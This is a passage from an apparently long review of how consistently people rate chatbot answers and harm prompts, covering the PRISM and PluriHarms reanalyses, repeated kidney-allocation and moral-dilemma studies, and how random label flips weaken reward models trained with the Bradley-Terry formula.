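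How much we can learn from these figures depends on how PRISM's participants came to see similar items. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Each participant typed an opening message, received answers from up to four models, and rated each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", without seeing the number it recorded. The conversation then continued with the best-rated model, which gave two answers to each later message, generated with some randomness. The task, including a survey, took 70 minutes on average.

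Participants were constantly scoring different answers to the same prompt, and many of the supposed inconsistencies seem to be cases of this. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the other 71, the rater gave different scores to different texts.

The problem is probably worse for the median of 56.4%, which is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 19.9%. An appendix also reports 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of them inconsistent, and the median presumably comes from this larger pool. PRISM's 8,011 opening messages, with four answers each, could supply up to 48,066 pairs that share a prompt, so most of the larger pool may consist of rival answers that a participant was comparing. A participant who scores a good answer 80 and a poor one 50 is doing what the task requires.

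### The 44 identical repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 in which the prompt, answer and model were the same. The scores in these pairs differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. They sorted the pairs by the likely cause of the difference.

| Likely cause | Pairs | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No opinion to express** ("non-attitude") | 25 (57%) | An accurate answer about whether you can bury a geocache | 89, 15 |
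| **An opinion formed on the spot** ("constructed preference") | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| **Misreading or confusion** ("measurement artifact") | 4 (9%) | A chatbot that repeats the user's question word for word | 47, 1 |
| **A real but unsettled view** | 1 (2%) | A chatbot that agrees that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63, 85 |

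The greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?", which one person scored 10, 50 and 100, belongs to the first group. Three scores make three pairs, so this greeting presumably accounts for three of the 44 pairs.

The percentages in the table reflect the researchers' reading of the texts, since nobody asked the raters why their scores had changed. The researchers put a pair in the first category if its content gave no plausible basis for a preference. All 18 pairs with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, went into this category, and none of the 18 pairs about matters of opinion, contested values, or creative and other set tasks did. Ghafouri and colleagues used the content to choose the category, so a strong link between the two follows almost automatically, though they see it as support for their scheme.

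The 44 pairs also don't show how often raters contradict themselves. As the researchers acknowledge, these pairs were in the sample only because their scores differed by at least 15 points, and the appendices don't give the number of identical repeats that received similar scores. Of the 683 similar pairs, 547 had scores less than 15 points apart. The rate of inconsistency could be anywhere from 7% (44 out of 591), if all 547 were identical repeats, to 100%, if none were. PRISM is public, so anyone could count the missing pairs and calculate the rate.

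The time between the two ratings is also uncertain. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the pairs as ratings from different occasions, but from the second message onwards, PRISM showed two answers from the same model together. A model may well produce the same reply twice when a user has only said thank you, so some of the 44 pairs could be identical answers on one screen, which a rater might have scored differently because the layout implied a choice. Other pairs may come from separate conversations, perhaps half an hour apart. In an opening round, the greeting would have appeared beside answers from other models, which could have changed between conversations. A rater who used the slider to rank answers might give the same bland greeting 100 next to a garbled reply and 10 next to three warmer ones.

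Even so, scores of 10, 50 and 100 do not look like a considered opinion of a greeting. The pairs show that a widely used preference dataset contains scores that carry little information. They provide much less evidence about safety judgments, because 26 of the 44 pairs concern generic or factual exchanges and only four concern contested values.

### Similar prompts in PluriHarms

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) collected harm ratings but no repeat ratings. Its 100 participants each rated the same 150 prompts once, in a random order. They imagined that an AI assistant gave a helpful and accurate response to each prompt, and scored the harm from 0 to 100. Asking about today's weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and asking how to traffic children across borders marked the top. The researchers chose many borderline prompts because they wanted to study disagreement.

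Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts in this set. They judged three pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. In each of the other four, they thought one prompt was clearly more harmful. For example, one prompt asked which personal details a school records about its pupils, and its partner asked only how the school records and shares grades.

The 35.7% inconsistency rate covers all seven pairs, so it includes raters who saw a difference that the researchers expected. In the four unequal pairs, raters scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in about 106 cases, which is over two-fifths of the 240 supposed inconsistencies. They scored the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in only 31 cases.

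The three equivalent pairs are a fairer test.

| Equivalent prompts | Average scores | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees held by Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find security flaws | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

The most extreme case came from the reactor prompts, where one person gave 100 to the first version and 0 to the second. But the group as a whole also scored the first version 15 points higher. The first version mentions ignoring alarms and rapidly increasing reactivity, while the second asks for a plan to maximise power output and suppress automatic shutdown. Either the wording shifted many people's scores in the same direction, or they saw a real difference in danger. Either way, the 15-point gap would probably reappear on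 a retest, so it is a different problem from random instability.

The security prompts provide the best evidence in either dataset that individual harm scores are noisy on borderline material. Of 90 people, 20 gave scores more than 30 points apart, although the averages were almost equal because upward and downward changes roughly canceled out. Some raters may have had a reason to change their scores, since only one version specifies that the researcher will not exploit the flaws.

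The Goldman Sachs prompts show how the ends of the scale can make ratings look stable. When people agree that a prompt is harmless, their scores are close to 0 and have little room to vary. A low rate of large differences in such a pair doesn't show that the raters were more careful.

Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, who scored two reworded pairs from PluriHarms. The rewording had a statistically significant effect for one pair but not the other. With so few people and prompts, the survey adds little to the larger dataset.

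### Do strict raters only look consistent?

The most alarming result in the paper concerns what happens when a developer removes inconsistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing them changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. With no repeated prompts to work from, they used a substitute for self-agreement. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, they then calculated:

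inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of the rater's scores

A ratio well below 1 means that a rater gives more similar scores to prompts on the same theme than to prompts in general. The researchers interpret this as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

That reading assumes that prompts on one theme deserve similar scores. This is unlikely in PluriHarms, which Li and colleagues built from sets of prompts that range from harmless to plainly dangerous on a single subject. One set ranges from the legal steps for buying a firearm to a guide to smuggling firearms. A rater who gives such prompts very different scores has a high variance within the theme, but may be judging each request carefully.

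Raters with lower ratios also scored prompts as more harmful, with a correlation of −0.65, and the more consistent half of the raters averaged 13.2 points higher than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that unstable raters are more permissive. The top of the scale could produce the same pattern without any instability. For example, two imaginary raters might rank ten prompts by the same underlying severity, but one adds 30 points to every score and the other subtracts 30, with all scores limited to between 0 and 100.

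| | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| **Five severe prompts on one theme** | 80, 90, 100, 100, 100 | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 |
| **Five milder prompts on other themes** | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 0, 0, 0, 10, 20 |
| **Average score** | 77 | 23 |
| **Variance within the theme** | 80 | 250 |
| **Average variance of random sets of five** | 468 | 468 |
| **Inconsistency ratio** | 0.17 | 0.53 |

Both raters would repeat every score exactly on a retest. The strict rater has a much lower ratio only because they scored three of the severe prompts at 100. Dividing by each rater's own variance was meant to correct for differences in how people use the scale, but it doesn't remove this effect.

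In a theme of mild prompts the effect reverses, because the lenient rater's scores cluster at 0. The overall result therefore depends on which themes dominate. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that harm to children, self-harm and crime all went with higher scores, so the scale's upper limit could explain part of the −0.65, and perhaps much of it. Repeating the analysis without scores near either end of the scale would give some idea of how much, but only a retest could show whether strict raters really are more consistent.

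The ratio also varies more between themes than between people. In the researchers' statistical model, themes account for about half of the variance in the ratio left unexplained by the other predictors, and raters for about a tenth. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variance in the ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that developers can't screen out inconsistent raters by their background, which seems right. The figures also suggest that a high ratio often reflects the mix of prompts in a theme rather than a fault in the rater.

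### The 18.6% of verdicts that change

To measure the effect on majority verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters at random and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. They drew first from all the raters, then from the half with lower ratios, and then from the half with higher ratios. The low-ratio half's verdict differed from the full group's on 17 prompts, and the high-ratio half's differed on 11.

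By the appendix's numbers, removing the inconsistent raters, as the paper recommends considering, would change the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts. That is 11.3%, not the published 18.6%. The published figure may also include the 11 prompts whose verdicts change when the consistent raters are removed instead, which would bring the total to 28 of 150, or 18.7%. If so, it combines the effects of two steps that no developer would take together.

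The 13.2-point figure needs a similar correction. It is the gap between the average ratings of the two halves of the raters, though Ghafouri and colleagues describe it as the shift in average ratings after filtering. Removing one half would shift the full group's average by only about 6.6 points, because that average lies midway between the averages of two equal halves.

Even 11.3% is hard to attribute to instability. The verdict also changed for 7.3% of prompts when only the raters with high ratios remained, so discarding either half of the group changes some verdicts. Many of the prompts are borderline by design, and a modest change in the average can move them past 50. Removing the more lenient half of any group will turn some "acceptable" verdicts into "harmful" ones. A useful comparison would be to remove random halves, or halves matched for strictness, and count the changes again.

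### Harm labels after several weeks

None of these studies asked anyone to judge the harmfulness of the same model output again after days or weeks. The physicians repeated their ratings after two weeks and the orthodontist after four, but they judged medical quality. PRISM's participants scored how good an answer was, and any repeats fell within a task of about an hour. PluriHarms participants scored the harmfulness of requests, not answers, and each person scored each request once. The nearest substitute is the hate speech experiment in Section 3, which used comments people wrote online.

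Retesting all 100 PluriHarms participants after a month would cost only about $1,600 in pay and would produce 15,000 repeated judgments of harm, most of them on borderline requests. Li and colleagues paid $15 an hour, and the median participant took 65 minutes, including time for 60 survey questions that nobody would need to answer again.

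## Moral choices repeated over several sessions

The retests of chatbot answers did not repeat harm labels over several weeks, but researchers have followed people's moral choices for that long. In the most thorough experiments, people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, and some faced the same choice as many as twenty times. The task resembles choosing between the answers in a preference pair. It also resembles giving a borderline safety label, because people have to weigh conflicting considerations.

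### Telling a trend from scatter

As Section 2 explained, a third session can show whether a changed answer lasts. If answers are pure scatter, with each person picking patient A with a fixed probability p and patient B with probability q = 1 − p, half of the people who switch patients between the first two sessions will go back to their first choice in the third. Nobody who has changed their mind for good will go back. The chance of answering A, B, A is p × q × p, and the chance of B, A, B is q × p × q. These add up to pq, which is half of the 2pq chance of switching between the first two sessions, whatever the value of p.

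Sociologists use the same logic on surveys that interview the same people several times. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two models of how a person answers:

active updating: answer now = previous answer + new influences

settled disposition: answer now = fixed disposition + temporary influences

Kiley and Vaisey used 183 questions from the US General Social Survey between 2006 and 2014 to test whether changes in people's answers persist (active updating) or fade (settled dispositions). Most of the apparent change was temporary or measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, and in public behaviour such as going to church. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to longer-running surveys in which people's attitudes change after major life events. Neither finding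 applies directly to raters, who might see an item again after weeks rather than years.

### Ten sessions in two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to judge 60 pairs of fictional kidney patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. The same six pairs appeared once per session in the first experiment and twice per session in the second. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their characteristics to make the repeats harder to recognise. They analysed answers from the 19 people in the first experiment and 52 in the second who gave at least half of the 600 answers.

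The researchers meant three of the repeated pairs to be easy and three to be hard. In one hard pair, patient A would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependents, while patient B would gain 20 years and had one elderly dependent. But B had waited two years longer and would be able to work 30 hours a week, compared with 10 for A. Participants chose A 63% of the time.

Boerstler and colleagues define stability as the share of a person's answers that match that person's more frequent choice. In the second experiment, stability averaged 99.0% to 99.6% for the easy pairs and 85.8% to 87.9% for the hard ones. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six pairs. In the first experiment, only one of the supposedly hard pairs really divided people, and stability on it was 89.7%. Across both experiments, people went against their usual choice in 10% to 14% of their answers to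 divisive pairs (the abstract gives 10% to 18%).

These figures look much better than the 74.5% self-agreement for hate speech in Section 3, but the share of departures is closer to a flip rate. The averages and standard deviations for the hard pairs imply self-agreement of about 80%.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then checked how often models from different sessions predicted the same choice of patient. In the second experiment, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs of patients. Models of a simulated person who followed a fixed rule without error agreed on 88.6%. The researchers take the gap as evidence that real people change how they decide, but someone with fixed priorities who wavers on close calls would also show less agreement than an error-free simulation. A fairer comparison would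 have the simulated person depart from the rule as often as real people depart from theirs.

Models of different people agreed on 73.4% of pairs, only about six percentage points less than models of the same person. This comparison makes people look more alike than they are, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person each used a single session of 60 answers, which leaves much more noise.

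### Four hundred people over three to five sessions

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with many more people. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 of those completed all five. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and all five took just over eight days. Each contained 60 comparisons, including six scenarios that appeared twice per session.

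The patients differed on up to eight characteristics. In the two simplest of the six repeated scenarios, one characteristic favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. In two more, two characteristics favoured each patient and four were tied. In one of these, patient A had no criminal record and did not drink, while patient B had three children and a healthier weight. In the last two, four characteristics favoured each patient.

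Depending on the scenario, people departed from their usual choice in 6% to 20% of their answers on average, and least often in the two simplest scenarios. Keswani and colleagues describe this as people changing their response 6–20% of the time, but they calculate it in the same way as the earlier study:

response stability = times the person chose their more frequent answer / times they saw the scenario

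Here are two imaginary people who each saw one scenario ten times.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Changes their mind** | A, A | A, A | A, A | A, A | B, B | 80% |
| **Scatters** | A, B | A, A | A, A | B, A | A, A | 80% |

Both people have a stability of 80%, although one seems to have adopted a new view in the last session and the other seems to waver. Stability ignores the order of the answers, which is the information that several sessions add. It also makes people look steadier than self-agreement would. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and 29 of them match in either row, so self-agreement is 64%.

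Even random choices would produce fairly high stability scores, averaging 66% over six presentations and 62% over ten, because whichever patient was chosen more often counts as the usual choice. On the least stable scenario, the average participant was therefore more than halfway from perfect consistency to random choice.

The study's other measure, model stability, measures how consistent the rule behind a person's choices is between sessions. For each session, the researchers fitted a logistic model that predicts a person's choices from weighted differences between the two patients. They then compared the predictions of the models from two sessions on 10,000 random pairs of patients and corrected the agreement for chance, much as kappa does.

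Models from sessions further apart in time agreed slightly less, but the rank correlation of −0.12 is only weak evidence of a trend. Model stability correlated with response stability at 0.65, and part of this correlation is probably due to noise. With only 60 answers per session, a few careless choices can noticeably change the fitted weights even if the person's priorities stay the same.

### Who simplified and who scattered

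The researchers divided people into four groups by splitting each measure at its median.

| Responses | Model | People | Change over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Started with a fairly simple rule and relied more and more on one characteristic |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Also simplified, from a more complex start |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many characteristics |
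| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most characteristics and kept shifting their relative importance |

Keswani and colleagues measured the complexity of a rule by its entropy, which is higher when importance is spread evenly over more characteristics. Entropy is 0.69 for equal reliance on two characteristics and 2.08 for equal reliance on all eight. It fell over the sessions in both groups with stable responses (correlations of −0.23 and −0.19) but showed no clear trend in the group with unstable responses and a stable model.

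The evidence that the 153 people in the last group revised their priorities is less convincing. The paper reports a correlation of 0.74 between session number and "model shift", the running total of squared changes in importance. That total can only rise, so a strong correlation with session number is almost guaranteed. Erratic answers would also spread the estimated importance over more characteristics. People in the last group answered faster than the group that was unstable only in its responses, and erratic answers could explain most of their pattern.

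Some people may be in the wrong group. Cumulative model stability adds up one term for each pair of consecutive sessions, so a person with three sessions has two terms and a person with five has four. Keswani and colleagues don't mention adjusting for this. Without an adjustment, a person who left early would look unstable.

The people who simplified may have learned what mattered most to them, or they may have grown tired and found a shortcut. Those who finished all five sessions also reported which characteristics had influenced them, and the groups with stable responses named more characteristics than their choices seemed to depend on. This fits a shortcut somewhat better than a considered change of principle, but the difference between groups was only borderline significant.

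### How much harder unstable people are to predict

Keswani and colleagues trained AI models to predict each person's choices. According to their summary, the error rate was "5–16%" (percentage points) higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. The gap was about 16 points for two kinds of neural network trained on one person at a time. It was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, but that model made more errors than the other two for every group.

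The relative increase is much larger than 16%. In one analysis of networks trained only on the first session, the estimated error rate soon after training was 13.9% for the stable group and 24.3% for the unstable group. The gap is 10.4 percentage points, a relative increase of 75%.

Some of the gap is unavoidable, because random variation in a person's own choices limits how accurately a model can predict them. But the error rate for the unstable group also rose, by only a few percentage points, as people made more choices after the training session. The rise was clear for models trained on the first, third or fourth session, and narrowly missed significance for the second. Random variation alone would keep the error rate high but level, so the rise suggests that some priorities also drifted.

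### Retests of moral dilemmas

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, retested six standard dilemmas in which someone can save five people by causing one death. In a first retest, 288 people rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should act, then answered again six to eight days later. The researchers changed the characters' names to make the stories harder to recognise.

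About half of the ratings (49%) changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. Those reversals averaged 3.56 points, so most were more than small shifts around the midpoint. The reversal rate ranged from 8% for a dilemma about transplanting organs to 20% for one about gas. Another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint, labelled "neither". If we treat the scale as three answers ("should", "neither" and "should not"), people gave the same answer about 75% of the time.

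Researchers sometimes use a single dilemma to classify a person as utilitarian, meaning someone who judges acts by their overall consequences. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that about one person in seven would get a different result a week later.

The reversals were spread across many people rather than concentrated in a few erratic ones. Of all participants, 46% reversed on none of the six dilemmas, close to the roughly 42% expected if everyone had the same chance of reversing on each dilemma.

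Average test-retest correlation was 0.66, which the researchers describe as replicating an earlier study by Helzer and colleagues. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier study correlated each person's average over five dilemmas, whereas this one averaged the correlations for single dilemmas. A person's average is normally more reliable than a single answer, so equal figures suggest that individual answers in the earlier study were less stable or that its yes-or-no format recorded less detail.

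Dilemmas of this kind set moral concerns against one another, which could make people's judgments about them unusually unstable. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared them with two questionnaires about moral values and found similar stability on three measures. But moral content alone does not seem to make opinions unstable. In five studies covering 19 topics, Luttrell and Togans (2021) found that attitudes were more stable when people saw them as more closely tied to their morals, even after controlling for the certainty and importance of those attitudes. People may hold steady views on whether crime or dependents matter and still change their answers when the two conflict.

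### Why an answer changes

There are several explanations for a changed answer, and they predict different patterns when the same question keeps coming back.

| Explanation | Pattern over several sessions | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| **No opinion to report** | Answers split about evenly, with no trend | Many people decline to answer if they can |
| **A preference built during the question** | Answers lean one way but shift with context | Wording and order affect the choice |
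| **Lapses of attention** | Occasional departures, even on easy items | Unstable answers are quick |
| **Fatigue or mood** | Answers match better within a session than between sessions | Changes follow tiredness or events that day |
| **Real reconsideration** | One change, which lasts | The person can give a reason |

The theory that many people have no opinion to report comes from Converse's (1964) *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*. He used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Their answers correlated about as strongly over four years as over two, whereas drifting opinions should have produced a weaker correlation over the longer interval. He concluded that some people held firm opinions and the others answered more or less at random, a pattern now known as non-attitudes. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* uses the same interviews to reject the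 claim that only 20% to 30% of the public had true attitudes. It argues that a person's answers can vary over time without being random or showing that the person has no attitude.

This can happen when people build a preference while answering. Ghafouri and colleagues, who used both theories to sort chatbot ratings, trace this idea to the psychologist Paul Slovic. People base their judgments on whatever considerations stand out, so they may respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which a developer could reasonably use. That person would repeat an earlier choice 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for someone with no preference, so it takes many repeats to tell the two apart.

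The kidney experiments are more consistent with weak preferences than with non-attitudes. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each characteristic, and used the weights to score the two patients in each pair. On the hard pairs, people were more stable when the gap between the scores was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.54. The calculation is partly circular, because the weights came from all of a person's answers, including those to the repeated pairs. Keswani and colleagues avoided this by estimating the weights from only the other pairs, and they also found that people were less stable when the scores were close. However, they don't mention putting everyone's weights on a common scale, so an erratic person could appear to find every pair close. Boerstler and colleagues did rescale the weights, which makes the shared finding more credible.

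Stability seems to depend less on the number of differences between patients than on how those differences balance. One pair in the earlier study differed on all five characteristics and still had 99.0% stability, because almost everyone favoured the same patient.

Lapses of attention can explain only a little of the instability. Lapses should be as likely on easy pairs as on hard ones, yet in the second experiment people departed from their usual choice on no more than 1% of the easy pairs. If people click at random when they lapse, half of all lapses still produce the usual answer, so people lapsed on at most about 2% of answers. On the hard pairs, unstable answers were also slower than stable ones, averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 for one pair. The researchers had already removed sessions in which people failed an attention check, so lapses may be more common among ordinary raters.

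Nobody has properly tested whether fatigue or mood affects these choices. Both kidney studies showed scenarios twice within a session, so researchers could compare agreement within a session to agreement between sessions, but neither paper reports that comparison. In *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices*, people answered moral dilemmas in two sessions, and some napped in between. Average choices barely changed in any group, though individuals may have changed in opposite directions.

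People sometimes do reconsider their moral judgments. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation. While explaining their reasoning, four changed their view of which characteristics mattered. One had dismissed the number of hours a patient could work after the transplant, then decided that it indicated quality of life. If an experiment recorded only the choices, researchers could not distinguish this kind of change from a whim.

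Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of their participants back for a third session to test whether people had reconsidered their answers. If people had changed their minds for good reasons, the changes should mostly have lasted. Instead, the odds of reversing on a dilemma were about five times as high for people who had already reversed on it as for those who had not. They conclude that reasons explain few of the changes.

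Their odds ratio is consistent with more lasting change than this suggests. Combined with an overall reversal rate of 12% between the second and third sessions, it implies that very roughly 30% of those who had reversed did so again. If their answers were purely random scatter, nearly half would have switched back, with the figure falling short of half because some would choose the midpoint. So some changes probably lasted at least another week. A direct count of the people who returned to their original side would settle the question.

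The participants' own accounts support the researchers' conclusion more strongly. About 16% said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it. They made about 19% of the reversals between the first two sessions, only slightly more than their share of the group. Scores on tests of open-mindedness and reflective thinking were also weak predictors of who would change their answers.

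### Which answer should count

When a person gives different answers to the same question, a developer has to decide which one an AI system should learn from. Keswani and colleagues leave that decision open because the right choice depends on why the answers changed.

People may consider a question most carefully when it is new, which is a reason to favor their first answer. If the kidney participants simplified their rules because they were tired, their first session was the best record of what they cared about. But first answers may also be the noisiest. In the dilemma study, the average correlation was 0.66 between the first and second sessions and 0.74 between the second and third. Some of this rise could come from participants remembering their earlier answers, or from inconsistent participants dropping out.

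One argument for using the last answer is that people discover what they think by making choices, so early answers are practice and later ones express a settled view. Under Kiley and Vaisey's active updating model, the latest answer already reflects whatever still matters from the earlier ones. Training methods that give recent choices more weight rely on a similar assumption. But if a person's answers only vary randomly around a fixed view, the last answer is no better than any other, and using it alone discards the information in the rest.

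When a person's answers vary around a fixed disposition, the best policy is to average them or take the most frequent choice. For someone with a flip rate of 15%, the majority of five independent answers matches the dominant label 97% of the time. But averaging can misrepresent a person whose disposition has changed. If someone first gives priority to patients with children and later to those who would gain the most years of life, a model trained on all the answers may learn a compromise that the person never held.

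An even split may also mean that the person is indifferent. Boerstler and colleagues object that the patients are not indifferent to who gets the kidney, so a system should at least represent the person's indifference instead of hiding it behind a slim majority.

Many philosophers would prefer the answer a person gives after reflection. In the method of reflective equilibrium, people compare their judgments of particular cases with their general principles and revise either until the two fit together. This could remove the contradictions that a retest exposes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note that two incompatible judgments of the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct, and reflection at least gives a person grounds for choosing between them.

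Reflection may change answers little, or may shift them in a particular direction. Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) had people decide a dilemma and then examine reasons for one or both options, and concluded, in the words of their title, that *Reasons probably won't change your mind*. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes research by Ng, Luke and Gawronski in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms. A developer who asks raters to reflect may therefore get different judgments, apart from any reduction in noise.

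Most of the changes in people's answers over days or weeks in these experiments look more like random variation on close calls than new convictions. A person's most frequent answer is therefore a sensible default. A later answer deserves priority when it persists over further sessions and the person can explain what changed. When someone's choices keep splitting evenly, the developer learns more by recording a weak preference or none than by choosing one answer.

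This dispute matters most when the goal is to learn what people themselves value. A rater who applies a written safety policy is judging by someone else's standard, so neither the rater's last answer nor the most frequent one is authoritative. If the rater keeps changing a label, the people who wrote the policy can decide what it requires and clarify the wording.

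## What unstable judgments do to reward models

Most preference datasets record each rater's choice only once, so a reward model learns from whatever the rater chose that day. If raters reverse choices at random, the model still learns mostly the right preferences, but more slowly and less strongly. If a temporary influence shifts many raters' choices in the same direction, the model can learn the wrong preferences.

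### From choices to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score and treats the rater's choice as partly random:

probability of choosing A over B = σ(score of A − score of B)

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the rater chooses A half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, the rater chooses A 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a gap of 2 and 98% for a gap of 4.

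For each pair, the reward model scores both answers and the training program calculates a loss, which is large when the scores disagree with the rater. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give the standard version:

loss = −log σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer)

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss, and each adjustment is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the rejected answer. For a gap of 2, that probability is 0.88 when the rater picks the lower-scoring answer and 0.12 when the rater picks the higher-scoring one. One flipped label on a fairly clear pair therefore cancels out about seven correct ones.

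When developers tune the chatbot on these scores, they penalize it for moving too far from the starting model. In the ideal case, a score gap between two answers multiplies their relative odds by e^(gap / penalty strength).

### What random flips do to a score

Suppose raters would choose A with probability p if nobody flipped, and each rater reverses the choice with probability f. A rater can record A by preferring it and not flipping, or by preferring B and flipping:

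recorded share for A = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f = 0.5 + (1 − 2f)(p − 0.5)

As long as f is below 0.5, the recorded share stays on the same side of 50% as p, so with enough labels the better answer in each pair still gets the higher score. But the share moves closer to 50%, which shrinks the gap between the two scores.

If all items are equally unstable, 75% self-agreement corresponds to a flip rate of 0.146. If everyone prefers A, raters then record A 85.4% of the time, and the best-fitting reward gap between A and B is log(0.854 / 0.146), or 1.76. Without flips, the gap would have no upper limit.

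| True score gap | Choices of A without flips | Choices of A with flips | Gap that fits the flipped data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 58.7% | 0.35 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 66.3% | 0.68 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 76.9% | 1.20 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 84.1% | 1.66 |
| No limit | 100% | 85.4% | 1.76 |

Large gaps shrink the most, which is a problem for safety because they separate acceptable answers from seriously harmful ones. With a penalty strength of 1, a gap of 4 would make the worse answer about 55 times less likely relative to the better one. If that gap shrinks to 1.66, the worse answer is only about 5 times less likely. A developer could weaken the penalty to compensate, but no single setting works for every pair, because the shrunken gap must be multiplied by 1.4 to restore a gap of 0.5 and by 2.4 to restore a gap of 4.

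Flips also make the gaps between scores inconsistent with one another. If A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2, A should beat C by 4. With flips, the gaps that fit the judgments are 1.20 for A over B, 1.20 for B over C and 1.66 for A over C. No set of scores can produce all three, because the first two gaps add up to 2.40.

### The cost in labels

More labels can make up for the weaker signal. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows theoretically that training on labels with flip rate f requires roughly 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many labels to guarantee the same quality. If all items have the same flip rate and self-agreement is a, the formula in Section 2 gives (1 − 2f)² = 2a − 1, so the developer needs roughly 1/(2a − 1) times as many labels.

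| Self-agreement | Labels needed, equal flip rates | Labels needed, clear cases and coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 1.25 times | 1.6 times |
| 80% | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 75% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 68% | 2.8 times | 7.7 times |

The last column uses the higher average flip rate that Section 2 gave for a mix of clear cases and coin flips. It assumes the developer cannot tell the two apart. A developer who could identify and discard the coin flips would need only the number in the middle column.

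These multipliers are accurate for pairs that split raters almost evenly. Measuring the gap in a lopsided pair takes a larger increase in labels. With a flip rate of 0.146, a pair on which 90% of raters would choose A if there were no flips needs 3.8 times as many labels, and one on which 99% would choose A needs 26 times as many. The size of a large gap has to be estimated from how rarely people choose the worse answer, and flips obscure those rare choices. Determining only which answer is better takes a smaller increase.

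### Randomness the model already expects

One could object that none of this is a special problem, because the Bradley-Terry model already treats choices as random. If a rater picks A 85.4% of the time, a reward gap of 1.76 may correctly describe a moderate preference. On this view, inconsistency is even useful, because if raters never varied, their choices would show which answer was better but not by how much.

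The objection holds when flips are concentrated on close pairs. A rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model goes against their usual choice 38% of the time when the gap is 0.5, but only 2% of the time when it is 4. The second kidney experiment in Section 6 showed roughly this pattern. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses a similar pattern to simulate errors in judging which of two preferences is stronger, and describes it as more realistic than uniform noise.

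In a Bradley-Terry reward model, frequent flips imply that two responses are close in quality. This assumption fails when raters carelessly flip pairs with a clear winner, and those flips limit the reward gap the model can learn. A 1% flip rate does little harm, since it still allows gaps of up to 4.6. At 14.6%, the limit falls to 1.76, and strong and moderate preferences look much alike.

It also fails when many raters shift in the same direction. If they all lean towards shorter answers at the end of a long day, a reward model would learn this as a real preference. Ghafouri and colleagues object that random-choice models cannot distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from changes caused by wording and presentation order. The effects of wording and order are the more serious problem for a reward model, because when raters have no view about a pair, their choices should eventually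 produce a reward gap near zero, which does little damage.

### Experiments that flip labels on purpose

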